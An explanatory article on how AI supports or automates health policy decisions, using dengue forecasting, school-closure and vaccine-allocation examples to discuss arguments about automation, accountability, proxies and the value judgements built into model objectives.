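# AI in health policy: decision support or automated decision-making

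## What does it mean for AI to support a health policy decision, or to make it?

In health policy, governments, insurers and public health agencies decide for whole populations which diseases to monitor, which treatments to pay for, who goes first when vaccines or hospital beds run short, and who qualifies for care. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that builds tools for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, now contributes to many of these decisions. A model may forecast next month's dengue cases, rank treatments by value for money or score one patient's request for an operation. How officials use these outputs, and how much they still decide themselves, varies greatly from place to place.

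Decision support and automated decision-making are opposite extremes. In decision support, a person or body uses a system's output as one input to a decision that they make and answer for. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without a person deciding the matter. Neither definition depends on how advanced the system is. A paper points formula can settle a case on its own, while a large machine-learning model (one that finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote) may only provide background for a minister's briefing. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise includes systems ranging from fixed rules to advanced AI. It covers both systems that give an officer a score or summary and those that replace the officer's judgement.

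### A scale with five steps

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For health policy, five steps are enough: the system describes, predicts, recommends, sets a default that a person may override, or acts. The table applies these steps to an invented district where dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, returns every rainy season.

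| Step | Output | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | A map of last week's cases | Working out what is coming and what to do about it |
| Predicts | A 70% chance that August's cases will pass the outbreak threshold | Whether to act, where and how |
| Recommends | A list of twelve communes to spray first | Accepting, changing or ignoring the list |
| Sets a default | A booking for spraying teams on Monday, which stands unless the district officer cancels it | Stopping it in time |
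| Acts | A dispatch order that goes straight to the spraying teams | Nothing in this case; somebody chose the threshold beforehand |

Real programmes fall at different points on this scale. Malaysia's DenMap, an example in *Proceedings of the 7th Asia Dengue Summit, June 2024*, only describes where dengue cases are. The health ministry receives notice of cases within 24 hours, and the software plots them on an online map.

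Vietnam's D-MOSS is a statistical system that predicts dengue cases. Every month since June 2019, it has combined several models with seasonal climate forecasts to estimate how many cases each of 63 provinces will have one to six months ahead. It also estimates the probability that cases will exceed an outbreak threshold, which the user chooses from four options. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) compared its forecasts from July 2019 to September 2022 with the cases that followed. D-MOSS beat simple baselines, such as the seasonal average, on almost every measure, though it performed less well during an unusually early outbreak in June 2022.

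Ige and Fakuade (2026) illustrate the third step with a drug-overdose example in *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health*. Epidemiologists used to tell a health commissioner that overdose deaths had risen by 12%, and the commissioner worked out a response. An AI tool can now identify the worst-hit communities and estimate how many deaths a larger outreach programme would prevent there. Ige and Fakuade add that the executive who receives the recommendation often can't see the assumptions linking it to the data.

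A pilot project in Vietnam came close to the fourth step. From September to December 2025, alerts from a forecasting system called E-Dengue triggered household visits in two southern provinces, An Giang and Tay Ninh, where volunteers encouraged people to clear the places where mosquito larvae grow. Provincial and local officials still had to draw up the plan and find the volunteers before the visits could take place. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers in operating proactive source reduction informed by an early warning system*, interviewed 15 of the people involved and found that local authorities were reluctant to commit resources based on a forecast alone.

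Sri Lanka offers an example of the last step, though it involves money rather than spraying teams. A Sri Lanka Red Cross Society protocol links dengue counts to emergency funds. In June 2026 the national dengue unit reported more than 1,500 cases in a week, which "automatically released" 77,140 Swiss francs from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), according to Anticipation Hub's *The Sri Lanka Red Cross Society acts to contain a dengue outbreak*. The money was meant to help 16,000 people, according to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026). Spraying more commonly requires an order. *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks* describes an arrangement in which crossing a threshold sends an alert to health authorities, who can then increase fogging.

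How much a system decides depends on what people have arranged to do with its output, and hardly at all on how sophisticated it is. The Sri Lankan trigger is a case count that anyone could check by hand, yet reaching it releases money. D-MOSS uses dozens of climate simulations, but its forecasts have no effect until an official acts on them.

### Deciding the rule and deciding the case

A rule-level decision is a choice of general policy, such as which groups get a vaccine first. A case-level decision applies a policy to one person, place or request, such as whether a 58-year-old woman with asthma may book an appointment this week. The Canadian directive makes roughly the same distinction, since it applies only to decisions that directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges.

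In Sri Lanka, people made the rule-level decisions a year before the money was released. *The Sri Lanka Red Cross Society launches the first simplified EAP* (Keerthisinghe, 2025) reports that the Red Cross, the health ministry, the dengue unit and the meteorological department agreed on five districts, two triggers and the actions that would follow. One trigger was forecast rainfall above 100 mm in the Western Province. The other was a weekly count above 1,500 cases in certain months, or a district count above one and a half times its monthly average. A system at the fifth step can therefore still involve a good deal of human judgement, but people exercise all of it in advance, about cases nobody has seen yet.

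That judgement can be wrong. The 2026 outbreak spread beyond the 23 high-risk zones in the protocol, with 29,964 cases in July alone, and IFRC (2026) reported an urgent need to extend the work to 35 more zones. A protocol can also be triggered when the expected event doesn't follow. The IFRC found that the event occurred in three of five such protocols activated by June 2025, all for weather hazards.

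A system that is only meant to apply a rule to cases can change the rule, as the E-Dengue pilot in Vietnam shows. Routine dengue control there starts from cases that hospitals have reported, and it widens to a whole village when, for example, incidence over two consecutive weeks passes 150 per 100,000 people. During the pilot, volunteers followed the existing national procedure for household visits, but E-Dengue's forecast replaced observed cases as the trigger. In effect, the policy changed from visiting places where people had fallen ill to visiting places where a model with an overall accuracy of 69% predicted they would. That may well be a better policy, but it sends help to different households, and some of them will get a visit for an outbreak that never comes.

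A simple formula can shift a rule in the same way. Brazil's health ministry classifies each week of dengue activity by comparing it with an "endemic channel", the range expected from past years. In *Early Warning Systems and Emergency Declarations During Brazil's Largest Dengue Outbreak*, Barberia, Boing and colleagues (2026) built that range from data for 2014 to 2023. Many states had epidemics in six of those years. Including the epidemic years may raise the threshold for calling a week unusual, but excluding them would discard more than half of the data. The ministry's guidance does not require analysts to exclude them. Whoever picks the years therefore helps set the point at which an epidemic officially begins, without changing the wording of the rule.

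### From prediction to recommendation

A predictive model estimates what is, or will be, the case. A prescriptive model proposes what to do. To get from one to the other, a system needs an objective, the quantity that it is built to maximise or minimise. In its simplest form the calculation takes each available action, lists the outcomes that might follow, and adds them up:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome, given the action × worth of the outcome)

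The system then proposes the action with the highest total. Data can inform estimates of how likely each outcome is, but the value placed on that outcome has to come from somewhere else. A model that predicts very well may still recommend badly if its designers gave it the wrong objective.

The quantity that matters is often hard to measure, so designers use a measurable proxy for it. Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, describes Obermeyer and colleagues' findings on a commercial algorithm that American health organisations used to predict patients' health risk. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for health, treating lower costs as a sign of better health. But the American system spends less on Black patients than on White ones, and Black patients are less likely to seek and obtain care, so the proxy made them look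 healthier than they were.

The objective that health economists know best comes from cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the extra cost of a treatment with the extra health it brings. To compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, analysts need one unit for both, and the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, according to a weight that normally runs from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose that a patient would live four years at a weight of 0.5 without a treatment, and six years at 0.75 with it, and that the treatment costs an extra 50,000 dollars:

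Health gained: (6 × 0.75) − (4 × 0.5) = 2.5 QALYs  
Cost per QALY: 50,000 ÷ 2.5 = 20,000 dollars

Sorting every treatment on a list by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) produces a ranking that a health service could treat as advice or use directly to allocate its budget. A payer still has to decide what cost per QALY is acceptable and whether QALYs are the right thing to maximise.

### What governments have done with AI so far

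Very little evidence has been published on this question. *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps existing research without judging its quality or pooling its results. The team searched three databases for work published between 2014 and 2024 and found 13,239 records. They read 73 papers in full, and seven met their criteria.

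All seven concern COVID-19. Two, from Chile and Canada, deal with vaccination. The other five deal with contact tracing, quarantine, lockdowns and limits on movement; two are from China and one each from India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Chile's system, among the more ambitious, was a dashboard that used mobile-phone movements, census data, antibody tests and case records to help officials manage contagion, hospital resources and the vaccine rollout.

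Campbell and colleagues distinguish analytical tools, which give officials information to interpret, from decision support systems in a narrower sense, which make specific recommendations for a particular decision. On the five-step scale, analytical tools describe or predict, while decision support systems recommend. In three of the seven papers, AI was mainly an analytical tool, and there is little record of its influence. Two papers reported a more direct link between AI recommendations and policy, and two described both an analytical innovation and its use in policymaking.

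Even the two "direct" cases look weak. In Canada, AI screened the large volume of vaccine research to build a library for the National Advisory Committee on Immunization. That was surely useful, but the software sorted papers and the committee worked out the guidance, which puts the case near the bottom of the scale. The other case is Saudi Arabia's app for movement permits and exposure alerts. According to the review, the Saudi paper does not specify which policies the technology informed.

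None of the seven compared decisions made with AI to decisions made without it, or measured whether anyone's health improved. They also show little about elected politicians in particular, because the review counts appointed health directors and chief medical officers as decision-makers, even though its title refers to elected officials. The small number is not a measure of how much AI governments use, because the search covered only work in English, left out conference papers, and could not find models that agencies used but never wrote up. Fournier-Tombs (2023), in *Local transplantation, adaptation, and creation of AI models for public health policy*, describes wide use during the pandemic for planning services, answering the public's questions through chatbots and tracing infections. She also quotes a verdict from *MIT Technology Review* that none of many hundreds of predictive tools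 made a real difference.

Campbell, the review's lead author, argues for doing more with AI in the 2026 viewpoint already mentioned, published in *JMIR Public Health and Surveillance* and focused on the United States. In emergencies, she writes, decisions move from health experts to governors, who hold the legal powers and often have no public health training. She proposes that AI could gather data for governors faster and help them compare options systematically and work through the trade-offs.

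Her list of obstacles is longer. A model that fits past influenza seasons too closely will fail in a new pandemic, and one that predicts hospital admissions from a single variable will miss what drives them. Agencies keep data in separate systems, and the data may arrive late or in incompatible formats. Politicians hesitate to back a model's recommendation under public scrutiny without a standard governance framework. Staff, security and constant retraining all cost money that is also needed for the rest of the emergency response. She notes that earlier digital health projects often had weak effects because the organisations around them were not ready.

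Campbell proposes a six-phase lifecycle: define the problem, build and validate the model, fit it into existing work and test it, deploy it, monitor and adapt it, and evaluate it afterwards. In every phase, AI supports decisions and is "never an autonomous decision-maker". This is a recommendation, and she supports it mostly with argument. In her main example, a state health department forecasts intensive-care demand two to four weeks ahead. A more severe influenza strain appears, the model underestimates admissions, and human reviewers catch the error within 48 hours. She doesn't name the state or provide data for the episode, so it reads as an illustration of how review should work.

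There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a signal is different from a decision. When Barberia and colleagues applied the ministry's risk levels to Brazil's 2024 dengue epidemic, 24 of the 27 states (counting the Federal District) reached the epidemic level. Eleven declared a public health emergency, the legal step that frees up money, all after crossing the threshold. Each additional consecutive week at the alert level raised the odds of a declaration by 23%. The classification was retrospective and used criteria from 2025, so governors didn't have these exact alerts when they made their decisions. Political alignment with the president made no detectable difference, though 27 states are too few to rule one out.

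In Vietnam, where the alerts did arrive in real time, a doctor at a provincial health department gave Do and colleagues a simpler explanation: without directions from the Ministry of Health, "we don't dare" act.

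## What are the arguments for letting AI decide, and for keeping it advisory?

The Vietnamese health officials who wouldn't act on a dengue alert without orders may have wasted a good warning, or they may have been right to leave the decision to the people entitled to make it. That depends on who should decide, and the arguments support different answers for different decisions.

Two invented cases help test these arguments. In the first, a district has 400 streets and enough teams to spray 40 a week against mosquitoes. A model predicts next month's dengue cases on every street. In the second, a new respiratory virus is spreading and a provincial government must decide whether to close all schools for four weeks. A model estimates infections and deaths with schools open and with schools closed. Under automation, the spraying teams go on Monday to the 40 streets with the most predicted cases,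 and schools are ordered to close whenever the model's calculation favours closure.

### Consistency, speed and the law

Cass Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) makes the case for automation from accuracy. Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who once headed the office that reviews American federal regulations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials make two kinds of error. Bias pushes their judgements the same wrong way, often because they rely on mental shortcuts. Noise makes them treat similar cases differently for no good reason.
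2. An algorithm gives identical answers to identical inputs and works from statistical predictors, so it has no noise and potentially less bias.
3. An agency should therefore use an algorithm where the gain in accuracy outweighs the costs.

The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) describes a proposal to settle the third step with an ordinary benefit-cost test. Algorithms help most where a person is likely to get the decision wrong and the algorithm is less likely to.

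Much of Sunstein's evidence in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) comes from bail decisions, in which American judges assess how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. He draws on work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that the strictest judges don't confine their strictness to the riskiest defendants. If they did, they could jail as many people as they do now and increase the reduction in crime by 75.8%, or keep the present reduction and jail only 48.2% as many people. Judges do especially badly with the highest-risk defendants, which Sunstein attributes to "current offense bias", the tendency to give too much weight to the current charge.

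Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in one line:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose officers' estimates of the number of dengue cases on a street are right on average but have a standard deviation of 4. Their average squared error is 0² + 4² = 16. A model that always guesses 3 too low is more accurate, with an error of 9. But if it always guesses 5 too low, its error is 25, which is worse than the officers' even though the model is perfectly consistent. An agency therefore has to measure a model's bias as well as its consistency.

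The sum also leaves out who is affected by the errors. Officers' mistakes affect different streets from week to week, but a model that undercounts one street because people there rarely see a doctor, and so rarely appear in the records, will undercount it every week. Sunstein accepts a version of this point, that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs, or the outcome they predict, already reflect it.

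Spraying suits his argument well because the choice recurs every week, clinics record the cases, and nobody gains when two officers with the same map send teams to different places. But spraying a street should lower its case count, so the office can't tell from the records alone whether a low count means the model was wrong or the spraying worked. It would have to vary the treatment of some streets at random to find out.

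The argument that AI should decide because it reduces noise applies poorly to school closures. Noise is variation around a right answer, but two provinces with identical infection figures may choose differently because their citizens differ in how much they care about lost schooling. Calling that difference noise assumes that one province has made a mistake. Provinces also close schools too rarely for anyone to build up a record of decisions like the one that exists for bail judges.

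In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) make the legal case for handing decisions to algorithms, and they value speed as well as accuracy. Their summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) describes two arrangements. In "adjudicating by algorithm", a system settles individual matters such as benefit claims and licences. The much bolder proposal is "regulating by robot", in which the system selects one rule from many possible ones and the agency embeds that rule in law.

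The argument from speed assumes that delay does harm and that slow human processing causes the delay. Human rule-making can be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years and 700,000 public comments. Both assumptions would be true of spraying in a city with 40,000 streets instead of 400. For schools, the first is true, because if infections double every five days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 2.6. The second is mostly false, because a model might produce its estimate overnight, and ministers, teachers and parents then spend the rest of the week debating it. Automation would save that time by removing the debate, which is a gain only if the debate was doing no good.

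The legal argument concerns whether agencies may let AI decide. American administrative law expects agencies to make expert decisions and to remain democratically accountable. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) argues that responsible use of machine learning could meet both expectations, perhaps better than agencies do today. Few people can follow how such a model reaches its result, but *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can satisfy the demand for openness by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) treats existing human procedures as algorithms too, and argues that officials should judge, for each use, whether the digital version would demonstrably improve on the present one.

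Agencies hold enormous power because they are supposed to respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency weakens this justification for its own power when it hands its judgement to a system.

In the spraying case, entomologists can address that worry by checking the list against what they know about the district's drains and water tanks, and a short notice can explain the purpose to residents. In the school case, people are fighting about the purpose itself, so explaining the model's design accurately won't settle much. Even where the law permits automation, the case for automating has to rest on other grounds.

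### Sætra's magical decision box

Henrik Skaug Sætra, then at Østfold University College in Norway, considers something more radical than automated casework. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks whether AI should have authority to form policy. He builds the defence on three premises:

1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental moral values, and those values are the standard for judging policies.
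2. Government should implement the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

It seems to follow that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. Sætra doesn't believe that AI can do this yet, and he calls his paper "null and void" until it can. To set technical doubts aside, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin and asks whether a society should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In tests, it far outperforms human experts, though nobody can work out how.

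He raises five objections himself. The table sets his replies beside the school case.

| Objection | Sætra's reply | Closing schools |
|---|---|---|
| People need full political participation | Few take part now, and a politics about basic values might draw more of them in | Parents who want to argue about this closure get a debate about values in general |
| People won't accept a government in which they have no part | Citizens still set the goals, and they can help to design the algorithms | The reply works only if the goals they set are precise enough to settle the case |
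| Computers shouldn't make decisions that affect people's lives | That would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assist; the real issue is accountability | The reply holds for schools and streets alike |
| Nobody can see how AI reaches its decisions | People can judge it by results, as politicians judge experts they can't follow | Nobody ever sees the results of the option not taken |
| Nobody clearly answers for the outcome | The producers can, or a human council that oversees the machines | Much depends on whether voters can remove the council |

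The defence depends heavily on the second reply, which assumes that people can state their goals separately from the policies. With spraying, they more or less can. A district council that asks for the fewest possible dengue cases, given 40 streets a week, has supplied nearly everything the AI needs. Goals and policies are harder to separate in Sætra's own public health example. He suggests that AI could run a pandemic response by applying the best measures for "a society's tolerance for risks", weighed against economic and other harms. To do that for schools, the AI would need an exact figure for how many extra infections are acceptable to prevent each lost lesson, and whoever set that figure would have largely decided whether schools close.

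Sætra's conclusion requires that people keep control of society's direction and values and have backup systems that let them step in. One reason he gives for the backup is that COVID-19 caused trouble for many models trained on normal behaviour. Governments consider closing schools when a new disease has just upset normal behaviour, so his third premise is weakest when they have to make that decision. He also notes that most people who build such systems work for profit and may write their own values into them, a risk that a magical box would not pose.

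According to the University of Oslo, Sætra also concludes that if human involvement in politics matters to his opponents, they may need new and stronger defences of it.

### Trade-offs, reasons and someone to answer for them

One defence starts with the rate of exchange. Suppose the model estimates that closing schools would prevent 40 deaths and cost 500,000 pupils four weeks of lessons each, or 2 million pupil-weeks in all. Closing comes out ahead if preventing one death is worth more than 50,000 pupil-weeks. Better data would sharpen the estimates without settling that exchange rate. The argument then goes:

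1. A system that optimises can find the best means to a goal only after someone has fixed the goal, and it learns to do so reliably only where similar situations recur.
2. In some public choices people disagree about the goal, change their minds as they argue, and face a situation without close precedent.
3. Such choices have no correct answer for a system to learn. Their authority has to come from a procedure that gives citizens an equal say and lets them reverse the result later.

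School closure fits the second premise on every count. Spraying mostly doesn't, because nearly everyone wants fewer dengue cases and each rainy season is similar enough to the last to learn from. But people in the district may not always agree on the goal. Suppose the last spraying team must choose between a street with ten expected cases, where every household has insurance, and one with eight, where nobody can afford a clinic. If spraying works equally well on both streets, sending the team to the first would prevent more cases, but many people would send it to the second.

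A system can help with such choices without making them. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study based on data from Thailand, describes a method that keeps competing goals separate instead of merging them into one score, so that people can see and deliberate about the trade-offs. The study claims better results than traditional approaches, but concludes that better technical performance doesn't automatically make algorithmic rule legitimate. Legitimacy also requires accountability, participation and a way to contest decisions.

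The argument from reasons is that people who must live with a decision can ask why it was made, but if nobody understands the model, they get no answer they can dispute. The philosopher John Danaher concludes that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* partly agrees, arguing that opacity isn't enough on its own but undermines legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. On that view, one has to ask what the opacity prevents a particular person from doing.

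A resident whose street was left off a spraying list needs to know which data the model used, so that she can point out errors, such as a clinic recording her neighbours' cases at the wrong address. A list of the inputs would be enough for her, even if the model's inner workings stayed obscure. But when schools are closed, parents want to know why their children should lose out to protect other people. A description of the model doesn't explain that, and neither does a minister who says only that "the model recommended it". Keeping AI advisory makes it possible for an official to give reasons, but the official still has to give them.

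Answerability is separate from explanation. *Trust, technocracy, and the public servant's bargain* (Wesley and Goertz, 2025) is about human experts, chiefly Canada's chief medical officers of health, but much of its reasoning also applies to machines. Public servants advise and carry out decisions. Ministers answer for those decisions to the legislature, and its members answer to voters. If an unelected expert makes the decision instead, voters lose control over those who govern them.

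Wesley and Goertz also argue that public health measures need "civic license", the willingness of citizens to accept a decision and make sacrifices for others. They say politicians who want to stay in power have to build it by persuading people, while technocrats have less incentive to do so and are more likely to rely on enforcement. Spraying needs little civic license, since residents mainly have to let the teams through, and the head of the programme can answer for a bad season. A school closure needs a lot, because it achieves little if families gather elsewhere.

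Their evidence for the practical claim is thin. The share of Canadians with a great deal of trust in public health officials fell from 59% in March 2020 to 37% in March 2022, and people with more trust were more willing to follow health measures. But most Canadians trusted health officials more than politicians throughout the pandemic, so these figures don't show that politicians would win more cooperation. They also argue that an independent medical officer misses the social and economic consequences that ministers discuss in cabinet. This objection applies more strongly to chief medical officers than to AI, because a model could, in principle, take data from every ministry. But voters still couldn't remove a model in an election.

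The World Health Organization (WHO) favours keeping AI advisory across health policy. Its discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) advises policymakers to "prioritize augmentation over automation" and to keep human oversight. According to the paper, good policy draws on research and data, and also on local context, lived experience and the values of the people affected. AI has shown promise with data analysis and modelling, but its usefulness for the other kinds of evidence remains uncertain, so policymakers should consider its output alongside expert judgement. The paper also cites WHO's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health, first issued in 2021, which treats human autonomy, safety, equity and the public interest as basic guardrails.

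Two of the risks WHO lists, over-optimising what is easy to measure and excluding stakeholders, apply directly to the school case. The first applies because hospital admissions are reported daily, while the effects of missed lessons take years to show.

The claim about what AI does well describes current technology and could become outdated as systems improve, but the claim about values would still hold. Applied as a general rule, WHO's advice would also burden the spraying office, where someone would have to approve 40 streets every Monday whether or not approval improved the list. How often reviewers catch mistakes is an empirical question. WHO leaves some room for exceptions by suggesting that policymakers "map tasks to comparative advantage", which could mean leaving a task to AI where people add little.

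### Sorting decisions by type

Caputo, who teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, divides the work of American agencies into three types and gives AI a different role in each.

Caputo expects AI to help most with Type 1 decisions, which are high-volume and leave officials little discretion, such as whether an applicant's condition meets the legal definition of disability. The criteria are set in advance, and an agency can estimate error and bias rates by sampling cases, which courts can't do by hearing one appeal at a time. Applicants must still be able to understand and contest the result.

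Type 2 is technical rule-making, such as setting an air-quality standard, where agencies combine science, economics and policy judgement. AI can make the rule-making record cheaper to produce and easier to check without replacing the experts.

Type 3 decisions are prominent trade-offs between values, such as drug safety and patients' access to new drugs. These decisions need democratic legitimation, and Caputo thinks no technical system can provide it, however capable the system becomes. A system that claims to resolve such a trade-off risks "values laundering", his term for hiding a moral choice behind apparent neutrality. AI can properly be used to show the trade-offs and who would win or lose under each option.

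Under this scheme, drawing up the weekly spraying list is a Type 1 task once someone has set the criteria, and setting the criteria is closer to Type 2. Closing schools is a Type 3 decision that includes a Type 2 forecast. The scheme therefore supports Sunstein's position on spraying and WHO's on school closures. This is also why better models would strengthen the case for automating the spraying list but do little for the case for automating school closures.

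To apply the scheme, somebody has to assign each decision to a type, and an agency that wants to avoid a public fight has good reason to classify a dispute as Type 1. Keeping AI advisory also wouldn't ensure democratic authority, which can be missing even when people make every decision themselves. Caputo observes that Congress often can't or won't settle Type 3 questions, which leaves agency staff to make value judgements without clear authority.

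A decision can also change type. In a year without an epidemic, a provincial legislature could vote that schools will close whenever forecast hospital admissions exceed the available beds by 20%. Applying that rule would be a Type 1 task that a system could do in seconds, much as Sri Lanka's weekly case count triggers the release of emergency money. Choosing the 20% threshold is the value judgement, and elected representatives would have made it in public. This would satisfy Sætra's demand that people set the goals, Sunstein's wish for consistency, and most of what Wesley and Goertz ask for.

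The rule is weakest against a new kind of virus. The legislators would probably have had influenza in mind when they chose 20%. If the next virus spreads little in classrooms, children will miss as many lessons, but the closure will free far fewer beds. Someone then needs the power to set the rule aside, and that person will face the original Type 3 decision again with less time to make it.

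## Where do value judgements enter an AI output?

A legislature that closed schools whenever forecast hospital admissions exceeded beds by 20% would be making a value judgement in public. Most AI outputs rest on several value judgements. The people who build a system often make them early, and they look like technical choices. The builders pick an outcome to improve, a measurable proxy for it, and the data to use. If goals compete, they weight each one. Someone then has to set the level of risk that justifies action and decide what to do when the evidence is unclear.

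### The outcome and its proxy

Suppose a health ministry has 1,000 doses of a scarce vaccine. Giving them to 80-year-olds would prevent 10 deaths, and giving them to 50-year-olds would prevent 3. Suppose also that an 80-year-old who survives can expect 8 more years of life, and a 50-year-old 32.

People aged 80: 10 deaths prevented × 8 years = 80 years of life  
People aged 50: 3 deaths prevented × 32 years = 96 years of life

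Given the same facts about the virus, a model allocates every dose to the older group if it is set to minimise deaths, and to the younger group if it is set to maximise years of life.

Once a ministry has chosen an outcome, it may find that nobody has measured it. In the best-known study of what can then go wrong, published in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for health. American hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex needs. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, the team compared each patient's score with their later costs and their chronic illnesses.

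The algorithm predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but they were not equally ill. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and at that score Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The team calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

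The researchers told the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million insured patients. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, asking the company to show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or to stop using it.

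The algorithm dates from the 2010s, but any newer model trained to predict cost would repeat the error. The choice of proxy depends on what the programme is for, and an insurer that only wanted to reduce spending could defend using cost.

### What the data leave out

Developers can choose a sensible outcome and still miss some of its causes. Bavli and Galea (2024), in *Key considerations in the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public health*, give the example of a campaign against teenage vaping. If the data describe teenagers but not the marketing that manufacturers aim at them, the system will propose ways to change teenagers' behaviour but no ways to restrain the companies. Human analysts can make the same mistake, and Bavli and Galea suggest only that AI may make it worse.

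Bavli and Galea also worry that some preferences are never recorded as data. Some communities want local clinics where women can give birth, even where trained staff are scarce and a hospital would be safer. A system can find comments about this online, but Bavli and Galea doubt that it can capture what people want unless someone involves them and listens to them. Their article is a commentary with hypothetical examples, so it identifies risks but doesn't show how common they are.

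Analysts sometimes fill known gaps in data with estimates. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the study from Thailand that keeps competing goals separate, had to correct for people under-reporting mental illness in surveys. Where the researchers had no second source, they multiplied the reported figures by between 1.2 and 2.5. That is a wide range when mental health competes with other programmes for money. The researchers report that the ranking of budgets stayed the same across the whole range. This kind of check would show an official whether the choice of estimate affected the result.

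### Weights on competing goals

Bavli and Galea ask how AI would decide whether to impose a speed limit of 25 miles per hour on every American road. The limit would save lives, but people also want to get to work on time. A system that maximises health alone would impose the limit. Somebody has to decide how much extra travel time is acceptable for each life saved before the system can take travel time into account.

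In reinforcement learning, that decision takes the form of numbers in a formula. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to plan lockdowns, testing and contact tracing in a simulation of the United Kingdom in early 2020. In its basic form, the reward is:

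reward = λ₁ × health + λ₂ × economy  
health = recoveries − ω₁ × infections − ω₂ × severe cases − ω₃ × deaths

The economic score has a similar structure. It counts the output of people who are well and subtracts the costs of testing, quarantine and lockdown, each with its own weight.

The weights can change which policy the program learns to choose. Suppose a strict lockdown scores −2 on health and −6 on the economy, while a light one scores −5 and −2. If the health weight λ₁ and the economy weight λ₂ are both 1, the totals are −8 and −7, and the program learns to choose the light lockdown. If λ₁ is raised to 2 and λ₂ stays at 1, the totals are −10 and −12, and it learns to choose the strict one.

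The weights inside the health score can have stranger effects. Each recovery adds a point, so if the penalty for an infection, ω₁, were 0.5, a person who caught the virus and recovered would add half a point overall, and mild infections would improve the score. The paper doesn't print the numbers needed to tell whether anything like this happened in the study, although its code is public. Oregon's officials openly set weights for categories of health services when they ranked them, but people who don't read the code can miss a weight in a reward formula.

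In the simulation, the program's best strategy kept infections to about 300,000, compared with 2.9 million under the measures the country actually took, and reduced the economic loss from 36.61% to 10.25%. Zhang and colleagues calculated those losses with the same weighted economic score that they used in the reward, so someone who thinks lockdowns cost more than they assumed would reject both the strategy and the result. Much of the advantage came from bringing the epidemic under control a month earlier. The program was trained on a simulation fitted to data up to May 2020, which ministers did not have in February.

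### Seeing the trade-offs without choosing

Analysts can avoid fixing the weight of each goal in advance by searching for every policy that might be best under some set of priorities. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto-efficient policies together form the Pareto front.

The Thai researchers looked for this front in Health Region 10, where 4.6 million people live. The budget had to cover nutrition, mental health, accident prevention and risky behaviour such as heavy drinking. They scored each way of dividing it on three goals. One was the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where a DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The others were DALYs averted per baht and how evenly the health gains were spread across five groups from poorest to richest. They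 found 127 Pareto-efficient policies, including these three:

| Policy | Budget (billion baht) | DALYs averted | DALYs averted per million baht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most health | 23.4 | 912,000 | 39.0 |
| Most health per baht | 17.1 | 872,000 | 52.7 |
| Recommended compromise | 18.7 | 847,293 | 45.3 |

The compromise costs 1.6 billion baht more than the policy above it and averts about 25,000 fewer DALYs. If it is Pareto-efficient, it must spread the gains more evenly. Somebody has to decide whether that justifies the extra spending and the smaller health gain, because the front shows only the size of the trade-off. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled method for choosing among the 127 policies. They warn that officials may simply pick the one that averts the most DALYs, which would bring back the single goal the method was meant to avoid.

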